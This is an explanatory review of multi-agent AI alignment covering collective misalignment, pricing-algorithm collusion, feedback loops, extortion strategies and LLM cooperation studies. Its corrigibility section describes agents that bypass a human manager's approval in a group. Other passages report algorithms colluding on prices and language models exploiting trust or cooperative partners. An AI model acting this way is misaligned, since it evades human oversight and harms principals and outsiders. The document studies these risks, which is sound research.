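# Alignment as a property of interacting AI agents: networks, feedback and the long-run fate of cooperation

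## What alignment means for a group of agents, and how the group is modelled

AI alignment is the field that tries to make artificial intelligence systems act in line with what people intend and value. Most of its definitions and tests deal with one system at a time. A person gives the system a task, the system acts, and someone checks whether the action was what the person wanted. Researchers call a system an *agent* when it chooses actions to pursue a goal. Today, an agent is usually a language model with tools or a memory. Its *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for.

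AI agents now often interact with other agents. One company's purchasing agent bargains with another company's sales agent, trading programs react to each other's orders, and a firm may put a team of agents on one job. The result depends partly on how the agents respond to one another, so checking each agent separately can miss problems. To describe alignment for a group, researchers have borrowed from game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others choose, and from network theory.

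### Why well-aligned agents can still produce a bad result

When there is more than one agent, "alignment" can mean several things. Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*, distinguish between an agent's alignment with the objectives of the agents it works with, with broad human values, and with the preferences of its own user. In their example, agents for a charity, two governments and a logistics company have to deliver medical aid together after an earthquake. The charity wants aid to go where the need is greatest, each government wants its own citizens served early, and the company wants low costs. Even if every agent represented its principal faithfully, the agents would still have to agree on where to send aid first.

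Carichon and colleagues propose "holistic alignment" as the standard for such cases, meaning that agents should work towards the shared task without sacrificing the range of their users' values or human well-being in general. This list of goals is reasonable, but it gives no way to trade one against another. For that, they point to *Pareto-optimal* outcomes, in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses, though there are usually many such outcomes.

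*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) gives the example of two self-driving cars that each choose between a motorway and a beach road. The motorway is worth 6 to a car that has it alone and 3 to each car if both take it. The beach road is worth 2 to a car that has it alone and nothing if both take it. Suppose each car has exactly its passenger's preferences and never miscalculates. Both cars then take the motorway, because it is the better choice whatever the other car does (6 against 0, or 3 against 2), and each passenger gets 3. Each passenger would average 4 if the cars took turns on the beach road, but changing one car alone would not help its passenger.

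The *prisoner's dilemma* is the standard version of this trap. Two agents each hold half of a data set that both principals need. Each agent can do the work of preparing an honest half or send junk with no effort. To *cooperate* is to benefit the other agent at some disadvantage to oneself, here by sending the honest half. To *defect* is to avoid that disadvantage while still benefiting if the other agent cooperates. The first number in each cell below is the payoff to the agent on the left.

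| | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent that defects gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. So an agent that faithfully maximises its principal's payoff in a single meeting defects, the other does the same, and both principals get 1 when both could have had 3. Mutual defection is the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. The exact numbers matter less than their order (5 > 3 > 1 > 0) and the fact that 3 + 3 is more than 5 + 0. Without that last condition, the players would do at least as well by taking turns defecting as by always cooperating. If one agent keeps defecting and getting 5 while its partner keeps cooperating and getting 0, the lasting pattern is *exploitation*.

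In both games the outcome differs from what the principals want, and this is the sense of *collective misalignment* that matters for the definitions here. The phrase can also describe a group that reaches an outcome none of its members would have reached alone.

### Splitting the principals' welfare into four parts

Sourbut and colleagues distinguish problems of control, between a principal and its agent, from problems of cooperation, between the agents. Either can make principals do badly, and either can come from wrong aims or poor skill. They define a quantity from 0 to 1 for each of the four combinations, in a game where every principal has one agent and only the agents act.

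Individual alignment compares an agent's payoffs with its principal's. The calculation subtracts a baseline from each set of payoffs and divides by their overall size, because doubling every payoff or adding ten to each leaves preferences unchanged. It then measures the distance between the two results, giving a score from 0 for exactly opposite preferences to 1 for identical ones. Individual capability is the share of the available gain that an agent secures, given what the others are doing. An agent that could get anything from 0 to 10 and gets 8 scores 0.8.

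Sourbut and colleagues measure collective alignment by how far each agent's preferences lie from those of an imagined extra agent whose only aim is the group's average welfare. Agents with stronger preferences count for more in the total. Collective capability measures how well the agents do together despite their differences. It is 0 if they do no better than the worst equilibrium that agents of their skill could reach, and it rises towards 1 as promises, messages, norms or anything else move them from selfish play towards the best possible average welfare.

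In the prisoner's dilemma above, the best average payoff is 3 and the equilibrium payoff is 1. The loss of 2 is 40% of the scale, which runs from 0 (each player's worst result) to 5 (each player's best). If the payoffs are instead 5, 4.9, 0.1 and 0, both players still defect, but the loss is 96% of the scale. Sourbut and colleagues prove that even when individual alignment and individual capability are perfect for every agent, the loss at the only equilibrium can be close to 100% of the scale.

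Even when control is perfect and collective alignment is arbitrarily close to 1, a game's only equilibrium can be about as bad as possible. Small mistakes can also compound. In some games, the error-free equilibrium gives everyone their ideal result, but agents that fall slightly short of their best replies can end up near the bottom of the scale. Even perfect individual alignment and perfect capability of both kinds guarantee the principals only a Pareto-optimal outcome, which need not have the highest total. If one agent scores its results from 0 to 100 and another from 0 to 1, a group that maximises the sum of these scores will mostly serve the first agent's principal.

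Sourbut and colleagues tested the theory in modest simulations. At each step they generated 25 random games with about ten possible outcomes each, held three of the measures at 0.9 and varied the fourth. The principals' welfare rose with each of the four measures. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attributed to coordination being easy in small games. They also tried to estimate the four measures from samples of play, and found alignment much easier to estimate than capability. This is a problem for auditing real groups, because if an agent has never had to work with others, there is no evidence of how well it would.

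A true prisoner's dilemma leaves no room for collective skill. Sourbut and colleagues acknowledge that defecting is the only sensible choice in one, and that agents with better means of cooperation would not be in it. A binding contract, or a second meeting at which agents can retaliate, changes the game.

### Counting conflicts in a mixed population

In *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) put people and AI systems into one population instead of pairing principals with agents. Within a given problem area, such as road safety or deciding what to buy, each member holds at most one goal. They define misalignment as the probability that two members drawn at random hold conflicting goals.

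If 100 members split evenly between two incompatible goals, 2,500 of the 4,950 pairs conflict, and the score is 0.51. If they split 90 to 10, the score is 0.18. The maximum score rises with the number of goals. For a large population spread evenly over mutually exclusive goals, it is two thirds with three goals and three quarters with four. Goals can also conflict partially. To combine several problem areas, Kierans and colleagues weight each pair by how much its two members care about the area, then average across areas.

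The score has an advantage over a single verdict of "aligned" or "misaligned" because it can show that the same two parties agree in one area and clash in another. It can also show that an AI system is aligned with somebody's adversary. But the score measures only what the members want. It leaves out how they act on it and who has power over whom, and these omissions matter a good deal in the case of a cartel.

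### Three ways to fail, and the price cartel

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort group failures by the agents' goals and by whether their cooperation is desirable. *Miscoordination* is a failure among agents with the same goal. *Conflict* is any outcome in which agents with partly different goals miss out on mutual gains, so it includes mutual defection in a prisoner's dilemma as well as wars and lawsuits. *Collusion* is cooperation that is undesirable because it harms people or agents outside the group.

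Hammond and colleagues demonstrated miscoordination with two copies of GPT-3.5, one specialised in American driving rules, under which drivers move right for an ambulance, and the other in Indian rules, under which they move left. The two specialists failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for unspecialised copies, although each had learned a sound rule. Today's models are far more capable than GPT-3.5, and they expect this kind of failure to shrink as agents get better at communicating. They do not expect the same of conflict and collusion, which arise from the agents' aims and may get worse as agents become more skilled.

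Collusion shows that cooperation is different from alignment. If the two agents set prices for rival petrol stations, with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating means keeping the price high and defecting means undercutting. When both defect, competition reduces their profits to 1 each. When both cooperate, they escape the dilemma and earn 3 each, at drivers' expense. Each agent serves its principal well, and the group does well by any measure that counts only the two station owners, but badly once the drivers are counted.

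The population score of Kierans and colleagues does include outsiders, but it works badly in this case. If two sellers want a high price and 98 buyers want a low one, 196 of the 4,950 pairs conflict, which gives a misalignment of 0.04. That is less than a quarter of the score for the 90 to 10 split, even though the two sellers can take money from all the buyers. A group-level definition therefore needs to specify whose interests count and who can affect whom.

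Real markets offer some evidence that pricing programs reach high prices on their own. Hammond and colleagues cite research by Assad and colleagues (2020) on German petrol stations, many of which adopted adaptive pricing programs from 2017. Margins rose by 28% where two stations shared a market, and by 9% across all markets with any competition. Hammond and colleagues read this as strong evidence that the programs had learned to collude. But the evidence comes from margins, and nobody observed an agreement. There may not have been one, since each program could have learned separately that undercutting is unprofitable.

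Loose terminology makes the confusion worse. Nandi and Eliott (2025), in *Misalignment Mosaic*, complain that researchers use "coordination" and "cooperation" interchangeably, and that observers then mistake coordinated behaviour for cooperation and cooperation for moral alignment. The petrol stations are a fair example. It is more contested whether aligning every agent individually would be enough if "aligned" included proper concern for outsiders.

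### Nodes, edges and a rule of change

The tables above describe one moment of choice. Whether cooperation lasts is a question about time, and it needs a model in which agents react to each other repeatedly. The usual one is a network. Each agent is a *node*. An *edge* is a channel through which one agent affects another: a message, a trade, or just an action that the other can observe. The *dynamics* are the rule by which the agents' behaviour, and sometimes the edges, change from one step to the next. In symbols, for agent i at step t:

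xᵢ(t+1) = fᵢ( xᵢ(t), outputs at step t of the agents with an edge to i )

E(t+1) = h( E(t), x(t) )

Here xᵢ is the agent's state, which for a language model would include its instructions and the contents of its memory, and fᵢ is the rule that turns its current state and its neighbours' outputs into its next state. E is the set of edges, and x is all the agents' states together. The second line lets the network change in response to what happens, as when an agent stops trading with a partner that cheated it. If the edges never change, the second line can be omitted.

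Quite different processes fit this form. Agents may copy the majority, which can lead a group to views its members would not hold alone. The process may instead be selection, in which successful types multiply, and then one can ask whether a population of aligned agents would withstand a few newcomers of another type. Hammond and colleagues point out that when agents learn, their strategies also change, so an audit of an agent at launch goes out of date.

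Changes to the links between agents can matter as much as changes to the agents themselves. Hammond and colleagues mention an online forum where AI bots meant to enliven the discussion ended up talking mainly to one another and pushed the human members aside. They worry that the same could happen in commerce if AI agents come to prefer other AI agents as partners because they answer faster or cost less.

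Some networks have no feedback loops. In one experiment, Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly, each time in a new style, and tested after every pass whether the text still supported correct answers to ten factual questions. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. The nodes are the successive rewrites, and the edges are the articles they pass on. Errors accumulate from one rewrite to the next, but later errors can't affect earlier rewrites.

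*Feedback* occurs when an agent's output returns to it, through other agents, as part of its input. In a *reinforcing* loop, a change causes more change in the same direction, while in a *balancing* loop it causes a response that reduces it. On 6 May 2010, the American stock market lost about a trillion dollars in 15 minutes while automated traders reacted to one another's trades. Later research, as Hammond and colleagues report it, found that the fastest programs did not start the fall but may have added to it. A temporary trading halt that day was a balancing response from outside the loop.

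### Two booksellers and a loop

A clear small example of reinforcing feedback involves two sellers and one book. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen describes how a colleague in his laboratory went to buy a spare copy of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic. Amazon listed used copies from $35.54 and two new copies, the cheaper of which cost $1,730,045.91. *The Genetics of Book Price Design* (Gregory, 2011) dates Eisen's post to 22 April 2011.

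Eisen kept reloading the page and worked out the pricing rules. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Profnath presumably wanted to be slightly cheaper. Eisen guessed that bordeebook, which had a better reputation with buyers, did not own the book and would buy profnath's copy if an order came in, keeping the difference.

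So there are two nodes, the pricing programs, and two edges, since each program takes the other's listed price as input. The rule of change is a pair of multiplications. One full round multiplies bordeebook's price by

0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.2684

which is growth of almost 27% a day, or a doubling about every three days. The figures in Eisen's account fit this closely. He saw bordeebook at $3,536,675.57 on the second day of watching. Eight more rounds at that rate give a price within $50 of the peak he recorded on 18 April, $23,698,655.93. The next day profnath's price was down to $106.23 and bordeebook followed at $134.97, which is 1.27059 times as much. Eisen concludes that somebody had finally noticed.

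Each program looks fine when tested alone. If the rival's price is held at $50, profnath lists the book at $49.92 and bordeebook lists it at $63.53. Both prices are sensible and match what the owners asked for. The fault is in the product of the two multipliers, which neither seller chose and neither program contains. The prices rose together as they would in a cartel, but nobody benefited. There is no sign that anybody bought a copy at the raised prices, and each seller had priced itself out of the sale.

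The loop is simple enough that we can easily see what would have kept it under control. In the table, profnath's rule stays the same and only bordeebook's changes.

| Bordeebook's rule | Product of the multipliers | What the price does |
|---|---|---|
| 1.270589 × profnath's price | 1.268 | Grows by 27% a round, without limit |
| 1.0017 × profnath's price | 1.000 | Stays practically where it started |
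| 0.9 × profnath's price | 0.898 | Falls by 10% a round towards zero |
| 0.9 × profnath's price, plus $10 | 0.898 | Settles at $98.49 |
| 1.270589 × profnath's price, minus $10, with a floor of $5 and a ceiling of $200 | 1.268 | Goes to $5 or to $200, depending on the start |

The loop is reinforcing when the product is above 1, and when it is below 1 any disturbance shrinks with each round. The fixed $10 in the fourth row only affects the price at which the loop settles. Adding $10 to the original rule would not have stopped the climb. In that fourth row, $98.49 is a *stable state*, meaning that the price returns to it after a small disturbance. Its *basin of attraction*, the set of starting points that lead to it, is every possible price. Bordeebook's price is within $5 of $98.49 after 50 rounds whether it starts at $10 or at $1,000.

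The last row is an invented example with two stable states, the $5 floor and the $200 ceiling. The starting price determines which one the price reaches. At $37.25, the growth in a round exactly cancels the $10 reduction. If the price starts a cent higher, it climbs to the ceiling, and if it starts a cent lower, it falls to the floor. This kind of threshold is called a *tipping point*. Groups of agents that can settle into either general cooperation or general defection often have one, and then a small push near the threshold has more effect than a large push far from it.

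### Agents that accept correction, in a group that does not

A person had to step in to end the Amazon spiral. For more capable agents, that safeguard depends on *corrigibility*, an agent's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove that agents that are each corrigible may not be corrigible as a group.

The starting point is a model that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, with one agent and one human overseer. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide. The agent is unsure how much the action is worth. The human knows but sometimes errs. With a typical setting, the human approves an action worth 1 about 73% of the time and blocks it the rest of the time. Waiting lets the human stop a harmful action, at the risk that the human wrongly stops a good one.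 The agent counts as corrigible if it expects waiting to be at least as good as acting at once or switching itself off.

Agrawal and colleagues model the agent's uncertainty about an action's value as a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and use β to measure how error-prone the human is. They show that the agent defers to the human exactly when μ lies between −σ²/(2β) and σ²/(2β). With σ and β both at 1, the limits are −0.5 and 0.5. Uncertainty about the action's value therefore makes the agent defer, while confidence in the action or a low opinion of the human's judgement makes it go ahead.

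Now add a second agent. A firm has two advertising campaigns, each under one agent, and a single marketing manager who can stop either. If both run, they share a budget, and the firm's profit is 40% of what the first would have earned alone plus 60% of what the second would have earned alone. Each agent expects 0.48 from its own campaign and −0.48 from the other's. Since 0.48 is inside the limit, each of them would wait for the manager if the other were off. With both switched on, the agents' expected payoffs are these (the first agent's come first):

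| | Second agent launches | Second agent waits |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| **First agent waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

If both agents start by waiting, the first can raise its expected payoff from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching without asking. Once it does, the second agent expects 0.03 from waiting and 0.10 from launching, so it launches too. The process stops there, at the game's only equilibrium in unrandomised choices. The manager has lost control of both campaigns, and each agent expects less than it did when both waited. Asking permission had become risky because the manager might reply by running only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money.

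The result resembles that of the prisoner's dilemma, but the agents have no conflict of interest. They all receive the same profit and differ only in their beliefs about it. In Hammond and colleagues' terms, this is closer to miscoordination than to conflict. Making the agents' goals more alike would not solve the problem, because their goals are already identical.

An earlier version of the paper has a cruder illustration, which Agrawal and colleagues offer as an aid to intuition and not as a case of their theorem. Two countries' cyber-defence agents face a crisis. If both wait for human approval, each side gets 6. If both act, each gets 3. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Both waiting and both acting are equilibria, and which one the agents reach depends on what each expects the other to do. The tipping point is a probability of two-thirds, above which an agent that expects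 the other to act does better by acting too.

In the advertising example, the expected value of 0.48 is close to the limit of 0.5, and an agent gains only 0.02 by deviating. But Agrawal and colleagues report the same breakdown under many other ways of combining the two payoffs, and they call it the norm. Their model is limited to two agents and one overseer, and the agents choose simultaneously, do not communicate, and have fixed beliefs that are known to each other. Communication might let agents agree to wait, or might give them a new way to mislead each other. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) earlier modelled two players who can always ask a human for supervision, but Agrawal and colleagues note that its results cover only two simpler special cases.

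Corrigibility does carry over from the agents to the group, for any number of agents and any beliefs, under one condition: the value of two actions together must equal the sum of their separate values. What the other agents do then raises or lowers all of an agent's options equally, so the agent still has the same reason to wait. A small departure from this condition can be enough to make an agent stop waiting. Suppose two campaigns help each other and earn an extra 0.15 when both run. An agent that expects 0.4 from its own campaign now has 0.55 at stake if the other launches, which is over the limit, so it launches as well. An agent that expects 0.2 would have 0.35 at stake and would still wait. Interaction of this size mainly affects the corrigibility of agents that were already near the limit, so a designer can work on both how much the agents' tasks affect one another and how sure each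 agent is of its own judgement.

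## Two agents that meet repeatedly: reciprocity and extortion

The smallest network with feedback has two nodes and one edge. Two agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 each round, and each observes what the other did. Because they remember earlier rounds, each agent can respond to its partner's past moves, so an agent's move affects how its partner later treats it. The rule of change is the pair of *strategies*. A strategy gives an agent's next move, or the probability of each move, for any history the agent can remember.

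### When the threat of retaliation is enough

Suppose both agents play *grim trigger*: each cooperates until the other defects, and from then on it always defects. After every round the game continues with probability δ. An agent that keeps cooperating with such a partner expects a total of

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

If it defects now, it gets 5 once and at best 1 in each later round:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

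Multiplying both totals by 1 − δ shows that cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which means δ ≥ 0.5. An agent that defects gains 2 once and loses 2 in every later round, so the threat works if the agents can expect at least one more round on average. Cooperation yields 30 and defection 14 at δ = 0.9, but at δ = 0.25 cooperation yields 4 and defection 5.33.

A milder threat sustains cooperation only if δ is higher. *Tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the partner did last. An agent that defects against it once and then goes back to cooperating is punished for one round, so it earns 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and then 3. This is unprofitable only if 3 + 3δ ≥ 5, so δ has to be at least two thirds.

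Neither threat works if both agents know which round is the last. Nobody can retaliate after that round, so both defect in it. Nothing they do in the second-to-last round can change that, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* states the standard result that mutual defection is the only equilibrium when the number of rounds is known, and that cooperation becomes feasible when the players can't foresee the end.

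Cooperation is feasible but not certain, because two agents that always defect are also in equilibrium, whatever δ is. Whether an agent should expect to do better by cooperating depends on how likely it thinks its partner is to cooperate. Suppose it thinks its partner plays either grim trigger or permanent defection. At δ = 0.6, grim trigger is the better choice only if the agent thinks there is at least a 50% chance that its partner plays it too. At δ = 0.9, a 6% chance is enough.

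### How one mistake spreads, and how forgiveness stops it

So far, nobody has made a mistake. Here two tit-for-tat agents are cooperating when the first one defects by accident in round 2.

| Round | First agent | Second agent | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3, 3 |
| 2 | Defects by mistake | Cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 3 | Cooperates (copies round 2) | Defects (copies round 2) | 0, 5 |
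| 4 | Defects | Cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 5 | Cooperates | Defects | 0, 5 |

The single defection passes back and forth indefinitely, and each agent averages 2.5 instead of 3. Similarly, a disturbance in the booksellers' loop neither grew nor died away when the product of the multipliers was 1. A second mistake can end the alternation, but it is as likely to lead to mutual defection as to restore cooperation. If both agents err equally often, they eventually both cooperate in a quarter of rounds, both defect in a quarter, and in the remaining half only one cooperates. The average payoff is 2.25, the same as if both agents chose their moves by tossing coins. Rarer mistakes make each phase last longer but leave the proportions unchanged.

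Grim trigger does worse, since one accident ends cooperation for good. *Generous tit-for-tat*, which copies its partner but sometimes answers a defection with cooperation, does much better. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) uses a version that forgives 10% of the time. In each round of the alternation above, exactly one agent is due to retaliate, so at that rate cooperation returns after ten rounds on average. If 1% of moves go wrong, two tit-for-tat agents cooperate in 50% of their moves over the long run, two agents that forgive 10% of defections cooperate in 92%, and two that forgive a third cooperate in 97%.

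A player that forgave more than a third of defections would be open to exploitation. In a game with no known end, a player who defects once gains 2 points, then loses 3 if the partner retaliates. If the partner forgives with probability g, the expected loss is 3(1 − g), which is smaller than the gain when g is above one third.

*Win-stay, lose-shift* offers another way to recover. According to the short history in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, it came after tit-for-tat, which won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournament, and generous tit-for-tat, the next champion. The strategy repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and switches after 1 or 0. After one accidental defection, two such agents both defect for a round, each receive 1, and both return to cooperation. Against a partner that always defects,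 however, the strategy cooperates every second round and averages only 0.5.

### Extortion with a factor of three

All these strategies treat the partner more or less as an equal. William Press and Freeman Dyson found that an agent can also force an unequal split, and that the other agent can do nothing within the game to change the ratio. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, call the wider family *zero-determinant* strategies, after the piece of matrix algebra they used to find them. Let sₓ be the extortioner's average payoff over a very long game and sᵧ the victim's. Each agent's surplus is what it gets above 1, the payoff from mutual defection. The extortioner enforces

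sₓ − 1 = χ(sᵧ − 1)

where χ, the extortion factor, is a number above 1 that the extortioner picks. For a factor of 3, one strategy that works looks only at the previous round:

| Previous round | Probability that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the victim cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

It is not obvious why these odd fractions should tie the payoffs together, but a short argument shows it. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, give the general form. Let a, b and c be the shares of rounds that end in the first three outcomes in the table. Over a long game, the extortioner must switch from cooperating to defecting as often as it switches back. It stops cooperating at a rate of (2/13)a + (1/2)b and starts again at a rate of (7/26)c.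 Setting these equal and multiplying by 26 gives

4a + 13b = 7c

The extortioner's surplus is 2a − b + 4c, and the victim's is 2a + 4b − c. Subtracting three times the victim's surplus from the extortioner's leaves −4a − 13b + 7c, which is zero by the previous line. The victim's choices change a, b and c, but the extortioner's surplus is always three times the victim's.

The victim therefore can raise its own payoff only by raising the extortioner's three times as much. These are the long-run averages for four ways of responding:

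| Victim's behaviour | Extortioner's average | Victim's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1 | 1 |
| Plays tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 |
| Tosses a coin each round | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always cooperates | 3.73 | 1.91 |

Against a victim that always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. The victim gets 3 in those rounds and 0 in the others, an average of 1.91. Press and Dyson show that full cooperation is still the victim's best reply, even though mutual cooperation would give it 3. Remembering more of the game doesn't help the victim. In their numerical experiments with an extortion factor of 5, a victim that adjusted its strategy in small steps, keeping the changes that raised its own payoff, always ended up cooperating fully. It then averaged 1.59, while the extortioner averaged 3.94.

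An extortioner exploits its victim through a reinforcing loop. When the victim cooperates more, the extortioner cooperates more in return, so the victim's payoff rises and it learns to cooperate even more. Because the extortioner's strategy stays fixed and only the victim adapts, an agent that faithfully maximises its principal's payoff will end up cooperating fully.

As the extortion factor grows, the extortioner's best payoff approaches a limit of 4.33 and the victim's approaches 1, where the victim has no reason to cooperate. At a factor of 1, the two split the payoff equally, and tit-for-tat is one of the strategies that enforce this split.

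A victim that understands what is happening can refuse by defecting. This lowers its own payoff by 0.91 a round and the extortioner's by 2.73, so an extortioner that notices may settle for a smaller extortion factor. Press and Dyson compare this to the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes a split and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. But refusal works only if the extortioner responds to it. Against a program that someone has set to extort and left running, refusing just lowers both players' payoffs.

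### What happens to extortioners in a population

Extortioners do badly against each other. If each of two agents tries to make its surplus three times the other's, both surpluses must be zero, so each agent gets 1. Consider a large population of factor-3 extortioners and unconditional cooperators in which everyone meets everyone. While extortioners are rare, they earn 3.73 and spread. As they spread, they meet each other more often, and this balancing feedback stops their growth when they make up four ninths of the population. Tit-for-tat agents can then push the extortioners out, because they do no worse against extortioners than extortioners do, and they earn 3 with each other.

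Hilbe and colleagues simulated populations whose members copied successful strategies and occasionally tried new ones. Extortioners were never the most common type in the larger populations, but they helped cooperation get started. In a population of defectors, an extortioner scores the same as a defector, so extortioners can replace defectors by chance. Win-stay, lose-shift can then replace the extortioners. Extortion lasted only in very small populations, where outscoring a few rivals matters more than scoring high.

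In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013), the strategies that did best were *generous*. Extortion links the two players' surpluses over mutual defection and gives the extortioner the larger surplus. Generous strategies instead link the players' shortfalls from full cooperation, and the generous player accepts the larger shortfall. If its factor is 1.5 and its partner earns 0.4 less than the payoff from full cooperation, the generous player earns 0.6 less. A generous player never outscores its partner in a single match, but two generous players get the full benefit of cooperating with each other, while a defector that does well against a generous player does badly against other defectors.

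Stewart and Plotkin used a simplified dilemma in which cooperating means paying a cost to give the partner a larger benefit. They call a strategy robust if natural selection never favours a newcomer that would replace it. When selection is weak, a generous strategy of this kind is robust if its factor is no more than (2N − 1)/(N + 1), where N is the population size. For 100 players, the limit is 1.97. They simulated 1,000 populations of 100 players that began with extortion, and on average these moved to generosity. When they allowed any strategy that depends only on the previous round, populations spent over 100 times as long near the robust generous strategies as expected by chance. Stewart and Plotkin, like Hilbe and colleagues, found that extortion loses. They also identified a strategy that can replace win-stay, lose-shift, which Hilbe and colleagues had found dominant in large populations.

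That conclusion depends on extortioners having to meet each other, which they don't if they belong to one population and their victims to another. Hilbe and colleagues modelled hosts and the organisms that live inside them, and found that the population that evolved more slowly became the extortioner and took more than 90% of the surplus on average. They mention buyers and sellers as another case of separate populations. A seller's pricing agent that rarely changes would fit the role of extortioner fairly well when dealing with buyers' agents that learn quickly.

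An extortionate strategy that fails under evolution can still exploit an opponent in a single match. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* describes laboratory experiments that paired people with computer players. When the game was long enough and people knew that their opponent was a computer, the extortionate program outscored the generous one. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given them. People generally learned to cooperate, although they could have refused out of pride.

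### Do language models reciprocate, forgive or exploit?

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports the widest comparison so far, with 25 models, 38 games and 51,906 trials. Ten of the games are about cooperation, and four of those are versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt stated that number. The average cooperation rate across the ten cooperation games ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives the percentage of cooperative moves for four models.

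| Model | Overall | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | 77.5 | 2.8 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Apart from GPT-5 Nano, which hardly ever cooperated, these models reciprocate, but they forgive much less than generous tit-for-tat does. Affonso classes Claude Opus 4.6 as a reciprocator and Gemini 3 Pro as a grudge-holder, but the evidence that they differ in forgiveness is weak. Claude made about 8 forgiving moves out of 179, and Gemini 3 Pro made 5 out of 181. The grudge-holder label has better support for Gemini 3 Flash, which forgave 0.3% of 1,875 defections.

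The models differ more clearly in the last round. Affonso describes Gemini's sudden defection as exploiting the trust it had built up. Defecting only in the last round is also the best reply to tit-for-tat in a ten-round game, scoring 32 points compared with 30 for cooperating throughout. The threat of retaliation can't explain why Claude still cooperated more than half the time in round 10. Affonso suggests that Claude treats cooperation as valuable in itself, but allows that it may just not have reasoned backwards from the end. In either case, if a partner defected in the last round while Claude cooperated, the partner would gain 2 points and Claude's principal would lose 3.

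The nine frontier models in the study, including the first three in the table, played only against fixed strategies and faced each strategy once in each game. Their behaviour may also not carry over to later versions. Cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% in GPT-5 Mini, while in Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over several generations. A company that upgrades its purchasing agent may unintentionally change how the agent treats suppliers.

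*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models in a prisoner's dilemma of up to 500 rounds, with each model playing a copy of itself. A game with a known end is a poor test of reciprocity, so the researchers told the models that the game would continue with probability 0.99 after each round. They varied how many past rounds the models could see and ran three matches per setting. With no memory, cooperation ranged from 2.7% to 81.7% across the models. When they could see one past round, all seven cooperated at least 99% of the time, which is strong evidence that feedback through memory matters.

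Remembering more rounds did not increase cooperation further. Five models stayed at or very near 100% cooperation however much they remembered, but GPT-OSS-20B fell from 92.1% with two remembered rounds to 36.2% with five and 20.6% with 80. Across four dilemmas, Liu and colleagues found that cooperation declined with longer memory in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game, probably because old defections stay in the prompt and keep provoking new ones. When the researchers replaced 78 of the 80 remembered rounds in one of the other dilemmas with invented cooperation, the models became much more cooperative, even though the prompts were just as long. Long memory thus pushes some models from something like tit-for-tat towards grim trigger.

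A cooperation rate of 100% between copies of a model doesn't show that they reciprocate, because unconditional cooperators would get the same score. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated in 56.1% of decisions with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners changed, as one would expect if the prospect of retaliation mattered to them. Most of the models cooperated about as much or more with changing partners, and the Qwen model cooperated in every round under both conditions. Such a model would be easy to exploit, despite its perfect score with its own copy.

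Some models exploit cooperative partners. A small reasoning model in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) became much more likely to defect once it inferred that its opponent always cooperated. In the seven tournaments of Payne and Alloui-Cros, which included almost 32,000 decisions by language models, Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku was the most forgiving, and OpenAI's models kept cooperating even where this ruined their results. The chance that a match ended after each round was 10%, 25% or 75%. At 75%, δ was 0.25, well below the threshold of 0.5. These were small models from 2025 or earlier.

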